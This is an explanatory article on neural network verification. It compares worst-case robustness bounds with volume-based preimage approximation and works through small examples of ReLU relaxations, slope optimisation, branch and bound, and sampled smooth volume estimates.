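# Worst-case and volume-based objectives in neural network verification, and how each is optimised

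## What do worst-case and volume-based verification each ask of a neural network?

Neural network verification means proving statements about a trained network's outputs over a whole region of inputs. Much of the interest in it comes from adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input, often invisible to a person, that flip the network's decision. A proof can rule out such changes throughout a region, but testing cannot, because a region of real-valued inputs contains infinitely many points.

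Most work in the field concerns robustness, which means that the network's decision stays the same for every input near a given one. Checking this only requires knowing how the network behaves at the worst input in the region. A smaller line of work concerns the set of inputs that lead to a given decision. Finding the whole set usually takes too much computation, so the aim is to find a subset that provably leads to that decision and has as much volume as possible. The survey *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) calls robustness checking forward analysis, because it starts from the inputs and bounds the outputs, and calls the search for the input set backward analysis, because it starts from a condition on the outputs.

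A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how much of the input space violates a property. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a toy network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and the property that its output is never negative. At the input (1, 0) the output is −5, so the property fails and a verifier can stop there. The verdict would be the same if the network violated the property only in a tiny region. But when the paper checks a grid with steps of 0.01, it finds violations at 8,951 of 10,201 points, or 87.7%.

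### Networks, constraints and preimages

Each layer of a ReLU network multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights and adds constants. Every layer except the last then applies ReLU(h) = max(h, 0) to each result h, and each unit that does this is called a neuron. ReLU is linear on either side of zero, so the whole network becomes one linear function once we fix whether h is negative or positive at every neuron. The network is therefore continuous and piecewise linear, possibly with a very large number of pieces.

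The input region C is the box of inputs under study, defined by an interval for each input coordinate. The property holds at an input x when every output constraint g₁, ..., g_K satisfies g_i(x) ≥ 0. Each g_i is a weighted sum of the network's outputs plus a constant, so one extra linear layer at the end can compute them all.

The running example comes from *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The title is short for "preimage approximation", and the paper appeared in the Journal of Machine Learning Research in 2025. Four parking lots fill the quadrants of a square with sides of length 2. A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of 10 ReLU neurons and four outputs takes a position and gives each lot a score. Its answer is the lot with the highest score. Here C is the whole square, and the property "the network answers lot 1" requires three constraints: y₁ − y₂ ≥ 0, y₁ − y₃ ≥ 0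 and y₁ − y₄ ≥ 0.

The preimage is the set of inputs in C at which the property holds:

preimage = { x in C : g₁(x) ≥ 0, ..., g_K(x) ≥ 0 }

For lot 1, the preimage should be roughly the quadrant where both coordinates lie between 0 and 1, if the network has learned its task. An under-approximation provably lies inside the preimage, so every point in it satisfies the property. An over-approximation provably contains the preimage, so every point outside it violates the property. Both are usually built from polytopes, which are bounded regions defined by finitely many linear inequalities.

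### From one neuron to a bound on the output

Both kinds of verification start by replacing the network with something linear. Suppose we know that a neuron's input h lies between l and u for every x in C. If l ≥ 0, the neuron just passes h on, and if u ≤ 0, it always outputs 0. Neither case needs any approximation. The trouble comes from unstable neurons, where l < 0 < u. For these, a linear relaxation traps ReLU between two lines:

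αh ≤ ReLU(h) ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l)

The upper line is fixed as the one joining the two ends of the ReLU graph, (l, 0) and (u, u), because no line that stays above the graph lies lower on that interval. The lower line can be any line through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1, since all of these stay below the graph. Setting α = 0 makes the line exact for negative h and loose for positive h, and setting α = 1 does the reverse. Each unstable neuron has its own α, and any choice of these slopes in that range gives a valid bound, so the slopes can be optimised.

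The next step carries these lines back to the input. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on a leading verifier, lay the procedure out. Start with g_i as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. To keep a lower bound on g_i, substitute the lower line for each neuron with a positive weight and the upper line for each neuron with a negative weight, since a negative weight turns an upper bound into a lower one. Now g_i has a lower bound that is linear in the inputs of that layer's neurons. Those are themselves weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, so substitute again, collect the coefficients, and repeat until only the network's input x is left. The result is a vector a and a number b with

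g_i(x) ≥ a·x + b for every x in C

Swapping the roles of the two lines gives a linear upper bound. The same procedure can compute the bounds l and u for each neuron by treating that neuron as the output. The whole pass takes about as much computation as the ordinary backward pass that computes a gradient.

A two-neuron example shows the steps. Let both inputs range over [−1, 1], and let

g(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 2.5

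Both neurons have inputs between −2 and 2, so both are unstable. The first has weight +1 and gets its lower line, α(x₁ + x₂). The second has weight −1 and gets its upper line, (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1, with a minus sign. Adding up gives

g(x) ≥ (α − ½)x₁ + (α + ½)x₂ + 1.5

Only one slope appears, because the second neuron's lower line never came into play.

The minimum of a linear function over a box takes one line to compute. If the box has centre c and half-widths r, then

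min over C of (a·x + b) = a·c − |a|·r + b

where |a| takes the absolute value of each entry. Each coordinate moves independently to whichever end of its interval makes the function smaller, which costs |a_j|r_j relative to the centre. The minimum therefore always occurs at a corner of the box. In the example c = (0, 0) and r = (1, 1), so the bound is 1.5 − |α − ½| − |α + ½|. At α = ½ it equals 0.5, which happens to be the true minimum of g, and the property g ≥ 0 is proved. At α = 1 it drops to −0.5, and nothing follows about the property, even though the network has not changed.

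Often no setting of the slopes is good enough on the whole of C, so tools then use branch and bound, which splits the region into parts and bounds each part separately. On a smaller part the intervals [l, u] shrink, the two lines are closer to the ReLU graph, and some unstable neurons become stable and need no relaxation. A robustness verifier discards every part whose lower bound is high enough and splits the rest again, either by halving an input interval or by separating the cases where a neuron's input is negative or positive. It stops when no part is left, when it finds an input that violates the property, or when time runs out, in which case it returns "unknown". Li and colleagues report that their verifier can process tens of thousands of parts at once on a graphics processor. The number of parts can still grow exponentially, so the choice of where to split matters a lot, and the rules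 for making it differ between the two kinds of verification.

### The two objectives

Write L_i(x, α_i) for the linear lower bound on g_i, with α_i standing for all the slopes that went into it, and U_i(x, α_i) for the linear upper bound. The worst-case objective is to push the proved minimum of g_i as high as possible:

maximise over α_i: min over x in C of L_i(x, α_i)

LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, give the objective in this form and note that solvers optimise it by projected gradient descent, taking a gradient step and then moving each slope back into its allowed range. They report that this technique, called α-CROWN, underlies the top two tools in the last two editions of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition.

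The volume objective uses the same linear functions. For an under-approximation it is

maximise over α₁, ..., α_K: volume of { x in C : L₁(x, α₁) ≥ 0, ..., L_K(x, α_K) ≥ 0 }

The set in braces is a polytope. It lies inside the preimage, because wherever L_i is at least 0, so is g_i. For an over-approximation, the upper bounds U_i replace the L_i and the aim is to make the volume as small as possible. (The slopes matter there too, although they belong to the lower lines. As LeCates and Wu point out, a neuron's lower line enters the upper bound on the output whenever its coefficient is negative.)

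The worst-case objective depends on a single corner of the box for each constraint, and it treats the constraints separately. The volume objective depends on the whole box and considers the constraints together, since a point counts only if it satisfies all of them. Computing the volume of a polytope exactly also takes much more computation than the formula above, so Zhang and colleagues replace it with a smooth estimate from sampled points, which gradient descent can optimise.

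The two also combine results differently after C is split into parts. The worst-case bound for C is the lowest bound among the parts, so one part that is hard to bound can keep the whole proof from finishing. Volume-based verification adds the volumes from each part, so a part with poor bounds contributes little or nothing but doesn't reduce what the others contribute.

In the parking example, Zhang and colleagues obtain −4.12x₁ + x₂ + 2.98 as one of the lower bounds on y₁ − y₂ over the whole square. Its minimum is −5.26, at the corner (2, 0), so it cannot prove that y₁ − y₂ ≥ 0 on the whole square. No better bound would help, because that corner belongs to another lot and the network is right not to answer lot 1 there. But the same bound is non-negative wherever x₁ is at most 0.72, so it proves that lot 1 scores at least as high as lot 2 on more than a third of the square. In the two-neuron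 example, the worst-case bound with α = 1 was also inconclusive, but the linear bound ½x₁ + 1½x₂ + 1.5 is negative only on a small triangle, so it proves the property on the other 23/24 of the box.

Zhang and colleagues define a quantitative property as the claim that the preimage fills at least a proportion p of the input region C. At p = 1, this is equivalent to ordinary verification, because the output property holds everywhere in C exactly when the preimage has the full volume of C. If the output property holds everywhere, the preimage is C and so has its full volume. Conversely, suppose it fails at some point x₀ in C, so that g_i(x₀) < 0 for some i. Because the network is continuous, g_i stays negative on a small ball around x₀. Even if x₀ is in a corner of C, the part of the ball inside C has positive volume, so the preimage has less than the full volume of C.

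This argument requires closed constraints, g_i ≥ 0 rather than g_i > 0. For example, a small ReLU network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). On the interval [−1, 1], the strict constraint |x| > 0 fails only at x = 0. A single point has no volume, so the set where the constraint holds has full volume even though the property is false. The box must also be full-dimensional. If some inputs are fixed, as when an attacker may alter only a patch of an image, C has zero volume in the full input space, and volumes have to be measured over the inputs that can vary. The equivalence also holds only for exact volumes, because an estimate of 100% from a finite sample can miss a small violating region.

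### How hard each task is

Even deciding whether C contains an input that violates the property is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one in polynomial time on every instance, and none exists unless P = NP. The standard reference is a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues, in which Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and repaired gaps in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. Katz and colleagues proposed guessing a suitable input and running the network on it, but did not show that such an input could be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which linear piece each neuron uses, which leaves a linear program that computers can solve in polynomial time.

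They also show that the difficulty comes from the combinations of active and inactive neurons, since the problem is solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons is bounded. They prove hardness even for a single hidden layer and a single output. The complementary problem, deciding whether the property holds for all inputs, is coNP-hard, where coNP is the class of problems whose "no" answers are quick to check. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, prove this for two layers and one output on any input region that contains an open set, so choosing a simpler region does not make the general problem easy.

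Computing the exact preimage is #P-hard. The class #P (read "sharp P") contains the counting versions of NP problems, which ask how many solutions exist instead of whether one exists. Counting is at least as hard as deciding, since a count also shows whether the number is zero. Marzari and colleagues showed that computing the number of violating inputs is #P-complete. A sequel, *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023), extends the hardness result to preimages, since anyone who can list the exact set can also count it. These results treat the input space as a finite grid, as fine as the machine's number format allows, and measure volume by counting grid points.

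The sequel adds that no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a constant-factor approximation of the count unless P = NP. So a fast tool cannot guarantee in advance how much of every preimage it will cover. Current tools instead attempt a task that *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) states formally. Given a target between 0 and 1, the tool must return disjoint polytopes inside the preimage whose coverage ratio reaches the target. The coverage ratio is the volume of the approximation divided by the volume of the exact preimage, so it is at most 1 for an under-approximation and at least 1 for an over-approximation.

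Matoba and Fleuret, in *Exact Preimages of Neural Network Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, compute preimages exactly by starting from a polytope of outputs and working backwards. Linear layers are easy to undo, because substituting the layer's formula into the polytope's inequalities gives new linear inequalities. To undo a ReLU layer with n neurons, they go through up to 2ⁿ patterns of negative and non-negative inputs. The layer is linear within each pattern, so each pattern contributes at most one polytope, and the preimage through the layer is the union of these polytopes. They then take every polytope in the union back through the preceding layer. They applied the method to networks that advise pilots how to turn away from an approaching aircraft, and obtained the exact regions in which each of five advisories is issued, whereas earlier work had relied on a grid of cells.

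Zhang and colleagues later timed this exact method on the parking network, which has two inputs and 20 hidden neurons. It took between 3,111 and 3,207 seconds for each of the four lots. Twenty neurons allow about a million activation patterns, but the exact preimages consisted of only 7 to 20 polytopes. Zhang and colleagues' own method computed each under-approximation in a little over one second, covering 92% to 96% of the preimage with three or four polytopes. On networks for aircraft collision avoidance, the exact method averaged 6,363 seconds. It could not handle their control networks, the smallest of which had two hidden layers of 64 neurons.

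Matoba and Fleuret conjectured that computing a preimage takes roughly as much work as a single verification, since both may have to go through every neuron activation pattern. This is plausible in the exponential worst case. In practice, a verifier can often stop early, at the first violation or once a coarse bound is good enough, whereas an exact preimage requires computing every piece of the set.

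The obvious alternative to computing the exact preimage is to approximate it, and robustness verifiers already had fast linear relaxations and a well-tuned search. Zhang and colleagues reused both, but observed that preimage approximation has a different goal. Robustness verification concerns the network's behaviour at the worst-case point of the region. Preimage approximation aims to reduce the total difference in volume between the approximation and the exact preimage, and a higher bound at one corner may not reduce that difference at all. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023), an earlier version of the work, had already drawn this contrast for the slopes α. The journal paper applies it to the splits as well, arguing that splitting the neuron that most improves the worst-case bound may do little to reduce the volume difference.

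## Why can the best relaxation for one objective be useless for the other?

A network with a single neuron is enough to show the conflict. Here is an invented example, small enough to check by hand. The input x ranges over C = [−1, 2], and the only output constraint is

g(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.5

The property g(x) ≥ 0 holds when x is at least 0.5, so the exact preimage is the interval [0.5, 2]. Its volume, which in one dimension is its length, is 1.5. The minimum of g over C is −0.5, and g takes that value at every x from −1 to 0.

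The neuron's input is x itself, which may be negative or positive, so the neuron is unstable. Its weight is positive, so the lower bound on g uses the lower line αx:

g(x) ≥ αx − 0.5

Because α is never negative, the right-hand side is smallest at x = −1, where it equals −α − 0.5. This worst-case bound falls as α increases, so the best slope is α = 0, which gives the true minimum, −0.5.

The under-approximation is the part of C where αx − 0.5 ≥ 0, or x ≥ 0.5/α when α > 0. At α = 0 the bound is the constant −0.5, so the under-approximation is empty. At α = 1 the under-approximation is [0.5, 2], the exact preimage, even though the worst-case bound has dropped to −1.5.

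| Slope α | Lower bound on g | Worst-case bound | Under-approximation | Length | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | empty | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5x − 0.5 | −1 | [1, 2] | 1 | 2/3 |
| 1 | x − 0.5 | −1.5 | [0.5, 2] | 1.5 | 1 |

Raising the slope α from 0 to 1 moves the error from positive x to negative x. The line lies α|x| below ReLU for negative x and (1 − α)x below it for positive x. With α = 0, the line is exact on the left, where g has its minimum, but is 2 too low at x = 2. With α = 1, it is exact on the right, where g crosses zero, but is 1 too low at x = −1.

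Gradient ascent on the worst-case bound would end at α = 0 from any starting point, because the bound falls at a constant rate as α increases. Even if it started at α = 1, which gives the exact preimage, it would move away from it. The length, by contrast, is 2 − 0.5/α when α is above 0.25 and zero below that, so a small change to a small slope has no effect on it. Similarly, on real networks, Zhang and colleagues found that the under-approximation was often empty in the early rounds of their search, which is one reason they use a smoothed estimate of volume.

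Both slopes give correct bounds. The two objectives choose from the same set of valid proofs, and they choose different ones.

A bound can be tight in the usual sense and still be useless for the volume-based objective. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of looseness. Geometric loss comes from replacing the set of values that a layer's neurons can receive with a larger, simpler set, such as a box. Functional loss comes from replacing the ReLU layer with a linear function over that simpler set. The paper shows that α-CROWN has no functional loss over a box, because some choice of slopes always makes the minimum of the linear bound equal to the true minimum over the box. The one-neuron example has no geometric loss either, since [−1, 2] is exactly the set of inputs the neuron can receive. So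 at α = 0 the bound is tight in this sense, but it doesn't identify a single input at which the property holds, because the definition only requires the linear function to equal the true one at a minimising point.

### The same reversal for over-approximations

An over-approximation uses an upper bound on g, and the corresponding worst-case aim is to prove the lowest possible upper bound on the maximum of g over C. If that bound is negative, the property holds nowhere in C.

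Take g(x) = 0.5 − ReLU(x) on the same interval. The property now holds when x is at most 0.5, so the exact preimage is [−1, 0.5], again with length 1.5, and the maximum of g is 0.5. ReLU has a negative weight here, so the upper bound on g comes from the neuron's lower line:

g(x) ≤ 0.5 − αx

The right-hand side is largest at x = −1, where it equals 0.5 + α. Setting α = 0 gives the true maximum, 0.5, but the bound is then positive everywhere, so the over-approximation is the whole of C, which is twice as long as the preimage. At α = 0.5, the proved maximum rises to 1 and the over-approximation shrinks to [−1, 1]. At α = 1, the proved maximum is 1.5, the worst of the three, but the over-approximation is exactly the preimage.

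The numbers match because this function is the negative of the first one. At every slope, the lengths of this over-approximation and the earlier under-approximation add up to 3, the length of C. Except at boundary points, showing that an input lies outside one preimage is the same as showing that it lies inside the other.

### One point or the zero crossing

The worst-case objective depends on the value of the linear bound at one minimising point. Volume depends on where the bound crosses zero, not on how far below zero it falls.

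Adding a constant c to g raises the worst-case bound by c at every slope, so the best slope for the worst case stays the same. But it also moves the point where the linear bound crosses zero, which can change the best slope for volume. Suppose g(x) = ReLU(x) + 0.5, which is positive everywhere, so the preimage is all of C. The linear bound is αx + 0.5. At α = 0 the bound is 0.5 and proves the property on the full length of 3. At α = 1 it is negative to the left of −0.5, so it proves the property only on a length of 2.5. Although α = 1 recovered the exact preimage in the earlier example, here α = 0 is best for both objectives, so neither slope is always best for volume.

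The two objectives agree in this case for a general reason. If some choice of slopes gives every constraint a worst-case bound of at least 0, then every linear bound is non-negative on all of C. The under-approximation is then the whole of C, and no other slopes can make it larger. So a relaxation that proves the property is always best for volume too. The objectives conflict only on regions where the tool cannot prove the property in one pass. Preimage tools spend most of their time on such regions, and the parking square is one of them.

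In deeper networks the slopes have a second effect, on which the objectives largely agree. The slopes in early layers help determine the intervals [l, u] for neurons in later layers, and so how loose the relaxation is there. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses this in its branch-and-bound verifier. A linear program, the usual alternative, must keep the intervals fixed while it optimises the output bound, because otherwise the problem would not be linear. Gradient descent can improve the intervals and the output bound together, and the paper shows that it can reach a tighter bound than the linear program.

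Finding l and u is a worst-case problem, because they bound the smallest and largest values a neuron can receive. A tool that maximises volume therefore still needs good worst-case bounds inside the network. It differs from a robustness verifier in how it handles the bound on the output.

### Several constraints at once

Under the worst-case objective, the K constraints give K separate problems, so changing the slopes for g₁ does not affect the proved minimum of g₂.

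Volume depends on all the constraints together, as the parking network shows. The lower bound on y₁ − y₂ was −4.12x₁ + x₂ + 2.98, and Zhang and colleagues also give a lower bound of 0.33x₁ − x₂ + 0.63 on y₁ − y₃. Computing the areas shows that each bound is non-negative on about 48% of the square, but both are non-negative on only about 16%. Enlarging the first region doesn't increase the volume if the extra area falls outside the second.

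As a result, one constraint can change which slopes are best for another. Consider a second invented example, again on [−1, 2]:

g₁(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 0.5

This is |x| − 0.5, so g₁ is non-negative on two separate pieces, [−1, −0.5] and [0.5, 2]. Both neurons are unstable. With slope α for the first and α′ for the second, the lower bound is (α − α′)x − 0.5. This gives a single linear inequality, so the under-approximation can't include both pieces. Setting α = 1 and α′ = 0 gives the right-hand piece, of length 1.5. Swapping the slopes gives the left-hand piece, of length 0.5, so the first choice is clearly better.

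Adding a second constraint, g₂(x) = 0.5 − x ≥ 0, excludes everything to the right of 0.5. This constraint is linear, so it needs no relaxation. The first choice of slopes now leaves only the point x = 0.5, which has no length, while the second still gives a length of 0.5. The best slopes for g₁ are now completely different, even though g₁ is unchanged. Adding g₂ doesn't affect the worst-case problem for g₁, where any choice with α = α′ still gives the true minimum of −0.5.

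For this reason Zhang and colleagues adjust the slopes for all the constraints together instead of tuning each constraint separately.

### Several parts of the input region

After a split, worst-case bounds combine by minimum and volumes by sum, so the same split can help one objective and not the other.

In the earlier example, g(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.5, suppose we split the interval at x = 1. On [1, 2] the neuron is stable, so g(x) is exactly x − 0.5. Its minimum is 0.5, so the property holds throughout [1, 2]. On [−1, 1] the neuron is still unstable, and α = 0 still gives the best worst-case bound, −0.5. The bound for C is the smaller of 0.5 and −0.5, so the split has not improved it.

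The under-approximation, however, has grown from nothing to [1, 2], two thirds of the preimage, even with the worst-case slope on the left-hand part. Changing that slope to 1 adds [0.5, 1] and completes the preimage, but lowers the worst-case bound for C to −1.5. A robustness verifier can discard [1, 2] once it has proved the property there, whereas a preimage tool has to keep it as part of the answer.

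Zhang and colleagues prove that when a tool splits a region in two, the under-approximations of the halves together contain the original one. They work through the network layer by layer to show that the final linear bound for each half is at least as high as the original bound at every point of that half. They keep the relaxation choices fixed throughout. If the tool chooses new slopes from random samples after the split, it may pick worse ones, so they state the result without that step.

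### What happens when every neuron has been split

Suppose we cut the interval at x = 0 instead. For x ≥ 0, ReLU(x) is x, so g(x) = x − 0.5, with minimum −0.5 and preimage [0.5, 2]. For x < 0, ReLU(x) is 0, so g(x) = −0.5 and the preimage is empty. There are no slopes left to choose, so the minimum over C (−0.5) and the preimage length (1.5) are both exact. The same cut makes the over-approximation example exact.

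*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines relaxation error as the area between the relaxing lines and the ReLU graph. Splitting a neuron removes its relaxation error and the choice of slope that made the two objectives conflict. Zhang and colleagues prove that once a tool has split every unstable neuron, the union of the tool's polytopes is the exact preimage.

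The worst-case side needs more care. Xu and colleagues prove that a verifier can split every neuron and still fail to reach an answer, if all it does after a split is replace the relaxing lines with exact ones. The trouble is that it forgets the condition that defines each part. Take

g(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x) − 0.5

on [−1, 2]. This function is never below 0.5, so the property holds everywhere. Splitting both neurons gives four combinations, and one of them requires x < 0 and 1 − x < 0 together. No number is both below 0 and above 1, so this part contains no inputs. But a verifier that forgets the conditions sets both ReLUs to 0, gets a bound of −0.5, and never completes the proof. An empty part does no harm to a volume, because it adds zero, but it can spoil a minimum. Xu and colleagues fix this by calling a linear program to detect such parts, and they prove that this makes the method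 complete.

*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) includes the conditions in the bound through multipliers β. For each neuron that the verifier has split, it adds a term that is never positive on that part, so the lower bound stays valid. In the example, the terms for the impossible part are β₁x and β₂(1 − x). If both multipliers equal β, the terms add up to β and the bound becomes β − 0.5. Any β above 0.5 makes the bound positive, so the verifier can discard the part.

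The multipliers can bring the conflict back in another form. In the first example, suppose the tool splits the neuron but still computes minimums over the whole of [−1, 2]. On the part where x ≥ 0, the bound with a multiplier is

g(x) ≥ (1 − β)x − 0.5

With β = 0, the minimum over the whole interval is −1.5, and with β = 1 it is −0.5, which is correct. But β = 1 makes the under-approximation empty, while β = 0 gives the exact preimage, so each objective can reach its exact answer, but with a different β. The tool can avoid this problem by treating [0, 2] as a separate region. In a larger network, this isn't always possible because the part where a neuron is active is usually not a box.

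The choice of relaxation therefore affects how quickly a complete method finishes, not the answer it eventually gives. Speed matters a great deal in practice because the number of parts can grow quickly. Xu and colleagues compared their verifier with an older one that used a linear program to bound each part. They kept the older tool's basic rule for choosing splits and attribute their verifier's speedup to faster bounding. On the easiest problems for a small image classifier, both tools solved everything, but the average time fell from 522.5 seconds to 11.9. The new verifier went through more parts, 2,589 on average against 585, but handled each one far faster. On the hardest problems for the same network, with a limit of one hour per problem, the older tool ran out of time on 35.2% and the new one on 13.0%.

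Both of those tools pursue the worst-case objective, so comparing them doesn't measure what is lost by choosing slopes for the wrong objective. For a preimage tool, that loss would be volume missing from the approximation when the search stops. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster successor to PREMAP that can stop at any point and still return a valid approximation. However, that approximation may cover very little of the preimage. In the one-neuron example, a tool that stops before its first split returns the whole preimage if α = 1 and nothing if α = 0.

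## How can a volume be optimised by gradient descent?

Robustness verifiers tune their slopes by gradient descent, but volume has no cheap formula to differentiate.

### Gradient steps on the worst-case bound

α-CROWN, which Xu and colleagues built into their branch-and-bound verifier, repeats a short cycle. The verifier computes the linear bound with the current slopes, takes its minimum over the box, and differentiates that minimum with respect to every slope. It then takes a small step that raises the minimum and moves any slope outside the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearer end.

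In the two-neuron example, the proved minimum was 1.5 − |α − ½| − |α + ½|, and its derivative is −2 when α is above ½. Starting from α = 1 with a step size of 0.1, gradient ascent moves the slope α to 0.8, 0.6 and then 0.4, while the proved minimum rises from −0.5 to −0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The slope stays at 0.4 because the derivative there is zero, and the proved minimum now equals the true minimum.

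Moving each slope α back into [0, 1] after a gradient step keeps the lower bound valid. If a step took α to −0.05, the line αh would equal 0.05 at h = −1, which is above ReLU(−1) = 0, so it would no longer be a lower bound.

As long as the minimum stays at the same corner of the box, its derivative is the derivative of the linear bound at that corner.

The backward pass consists of ordinary tensor operations, so the software that trains neural networks can compute the derivatives automatically. LeCates and Wu write that their tool takes its starting slopes from a quick heuristic, creates a slope only for unstable neurons, and reruns the whole backward pass at every optimisation step. Xu and colleagues report that bounding a region this way can be one or two orders of magnitude faster than solving a linear program.

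Gradient descent may still miss the best slopes. The problem is nonconvex because slopes in successive layers multiply one another, and the early ones also change the intervals [l, u] in later layers. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier result that, if the intervals are held fixed, the best slopes give exactly the same bound as the linear program.

### Why an exact volume is too expensive

To optimise volume in the same way, a tool would need to compute the volume of a polytope at every step. Dyer and Frieze (1988), in *On the Complexity of Computing the Volume of a Polyhedron*, proved that this is as hard as computing the permanent of a matrix, whether the polytope is given by its facets or by its vertices. The facet result applies here because a preimage tool stores its polytope as a list of linear inequalities. The permanent, which has the determinant's formula with every minus sign changed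 to a plus, is #P-hard to compute. Lovasz and Simonovits (1993) credit Khachiyan as well as Dyer and Frieze with showing that exact volume is hard to compute.

A single constraint already shows the difference from the worst-case problem. Take the unit box in d dimensions and cut it with the inequality a·x ≤ b, where every entry of a is positive. The volume that remains is

volume = 1/(d! · a₁a₂⋯a_d) × Σ (−1)^|v| · max(b − a·v, 0)^d

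The sum runs over all 2^d corners v of the box, where |v| is the number of ones in v. The minimum of a linear function over the box can be computed from one corner, but this sum would have about 10²³⁶ terms for a 784-pixel handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset.

The difficulty comes from the dimension. An online survey entry, *Volume*, lists the problem as solvable in polynomial time when the dimension is fixed, so the exact area is easy to compute for the parking network, which has two inputs. The entry also lists a randomised method that runs in polynomial time in any dimension and, with probability at least 3/4, gets within a chosen percentage of the true volume. But that method only estimates the volume of one given polytope, and gradient descent also requires the rate at which the volume changes with the slopes. Zhang and colleagues similarly wrote in their first paper that specialised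 volume tools do not permit easy optimisation over α.

### Counting sampled points

Zhang and colleagues instead draw N points x₁, ..., x_N uniformly from the region and count how many lie in the polytope. A point is in the under-approximation exactly when the smallest of its K linear bounds is at least 0, so the estimate is

volume ≈ vol(C)/N × (number of points x_j with min over i of L_i(x_j, α_i) ≥ 0)

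With 10,000 points, nine constraints and 784 inputs, this takes about 70 million multiplications, which a graphics processor does almost instantly.

However, gradient descent cannot optimise the count, because its derivative is zero wherever it is defined. Take the constraint g(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.5 again, this time on the interval [−2, 1], and suppose the sample is −1.6, −0.7, 0.3 and 0.8. The under-approximation is the set where αx − 0.5 ≥ 0. It contains none of the four points until α reaches 0.625, when 0.8 enters and the estimated length jumps from 0 to 0.75. No other point ever enters. A gradient step from α = 0.3 would therefore leave α at 0.3. More points would make the jumps smaller, but the estimate would still be flat between them.

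### Replacing the count with a smooth score

Zhang and colleagues make the estimate differentiable with two replacements.

The first replaces the yes-or-no test of whether a point is in the polytope with the sigmoid function σ(y) = 1/(1 + e^(−y)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals ½ at y = 0. Points far inside the polytope score close to 1, and points far outside score close to 0. A point just outside scores a little under ½, and its score rises if a change of slope brings the boundary closer. The score therefore shows the tool which way to change the slope even when the polytope is empty.

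The second replacement is for the minimum over the constraints. The minimum has a kink wherever two bounds are equal, and it passes a gradient to only one of them. Zhang and colleagues use the log-sum-exp function,

LSE(y₁, ..., y_K) = log(e^(y₁) + ... + e^(y_K))

which is a smooth version of the maximum. Changing the signs of the inputs and of the result turns it into a smooth minimum. Altogether, the quantity that the tool maximises for an under-approximation is

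J(α₁, ..., α_K) = vol(C)/N × Σ_j σ( −LSE( −L₁(x_j, α₁), ..., −L_K(x_j, α_K) ) )

This is simpler than it looks. The exponential in the sigmoid cancels the logarithm, so the score of a point x is

s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−L₁(x)) + ... + e^(−L_K(x)))

For an over-approximation, the tool puts the upper bounds U_i into the same formula and minimises the result.

The log-sum-exp function is never below the true maximum and is at most log K above it. This is because the sum of exponentials is at least its largest term, whose logarithm is the maximum, and at most K times that term, which adds log K. The smooth minimum is therefore at most log K too low. With one constraint there is no error. A classifier with ten classes needs nine constraints, so the error can reach log 9, or about 2.2. If all nine linear bounds equal 2 at some point, that point is well inside the under-approximation, but its score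 is only 0.45, as if it were just outside.

The derivative of the score shows how this objective differs from the worst-case one. Changing the bound L_i at a point x changes the score there at the rate

∂s/∂L_i = s(x)² · e^(−L_i(x))

At the point (0.5, 0.5), the two parking bounds from earlier, −4.12x₁ + x₂ + 2.98 and 0.33x₁ − x₂ + 0.63, have values of 1.42 and about 0.30. Using only these two constraints, the score is 0.50, and the rates are 0.06 for the first bound and 0.19 for the second, so the gradient puts three times as much weight on the bound that is closer to failing. At (1.5, 0.5), the values are −2.70 and about 0.63. Almost all of the weight is now on the first bound, but its rate is only 0.055 because the point is far outside the polytope.

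Each gradient step adds up these contributions over the whole sample, so points near the boundary of the polytope tend to affect the step most. The constraints also interact. If L₂ is strongly negative at a point, s(x) stays close to zero there even if L₁ rises.

Zhang and colleagues tested how many sample points are needed on a network for Cartpole, a control task where a pole is balanced on a moving cart. The number of polytopes needed to reach the target coverage fell as the sample grew, then levelled off at about 10,000 points, the size they used. Their tool also uses the sample to choose where to split, so the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better slopes.

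### Why sampling error cannot make the set wrong

The under-approximation is still proved correct, even though the score is computed with approximations (samples, sigmoids and smooth minimums). The tool uses the score only to choose the slopes, then returns the polytope they define, which is valid for any slopes between 0 and 1. An unlucky sample can make the polytope smaller than necessary, or even empty, but it cannot add a point that violates the property. For over-approximations, a poor choice of slopes leaves the set too large, but the set still contains the whole preimage.

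The guarantee covers the set but not the estimate of its volume, which needs its own confidence intervals. The smooth score would be a particularly poor estimate because it gives some weight to points outside the polytope. Björklund and colleagues instead use plain counts of the points in the approximation and in the preimage to decide whether to stop their search.

### When the smooth score prefers the wrong slope

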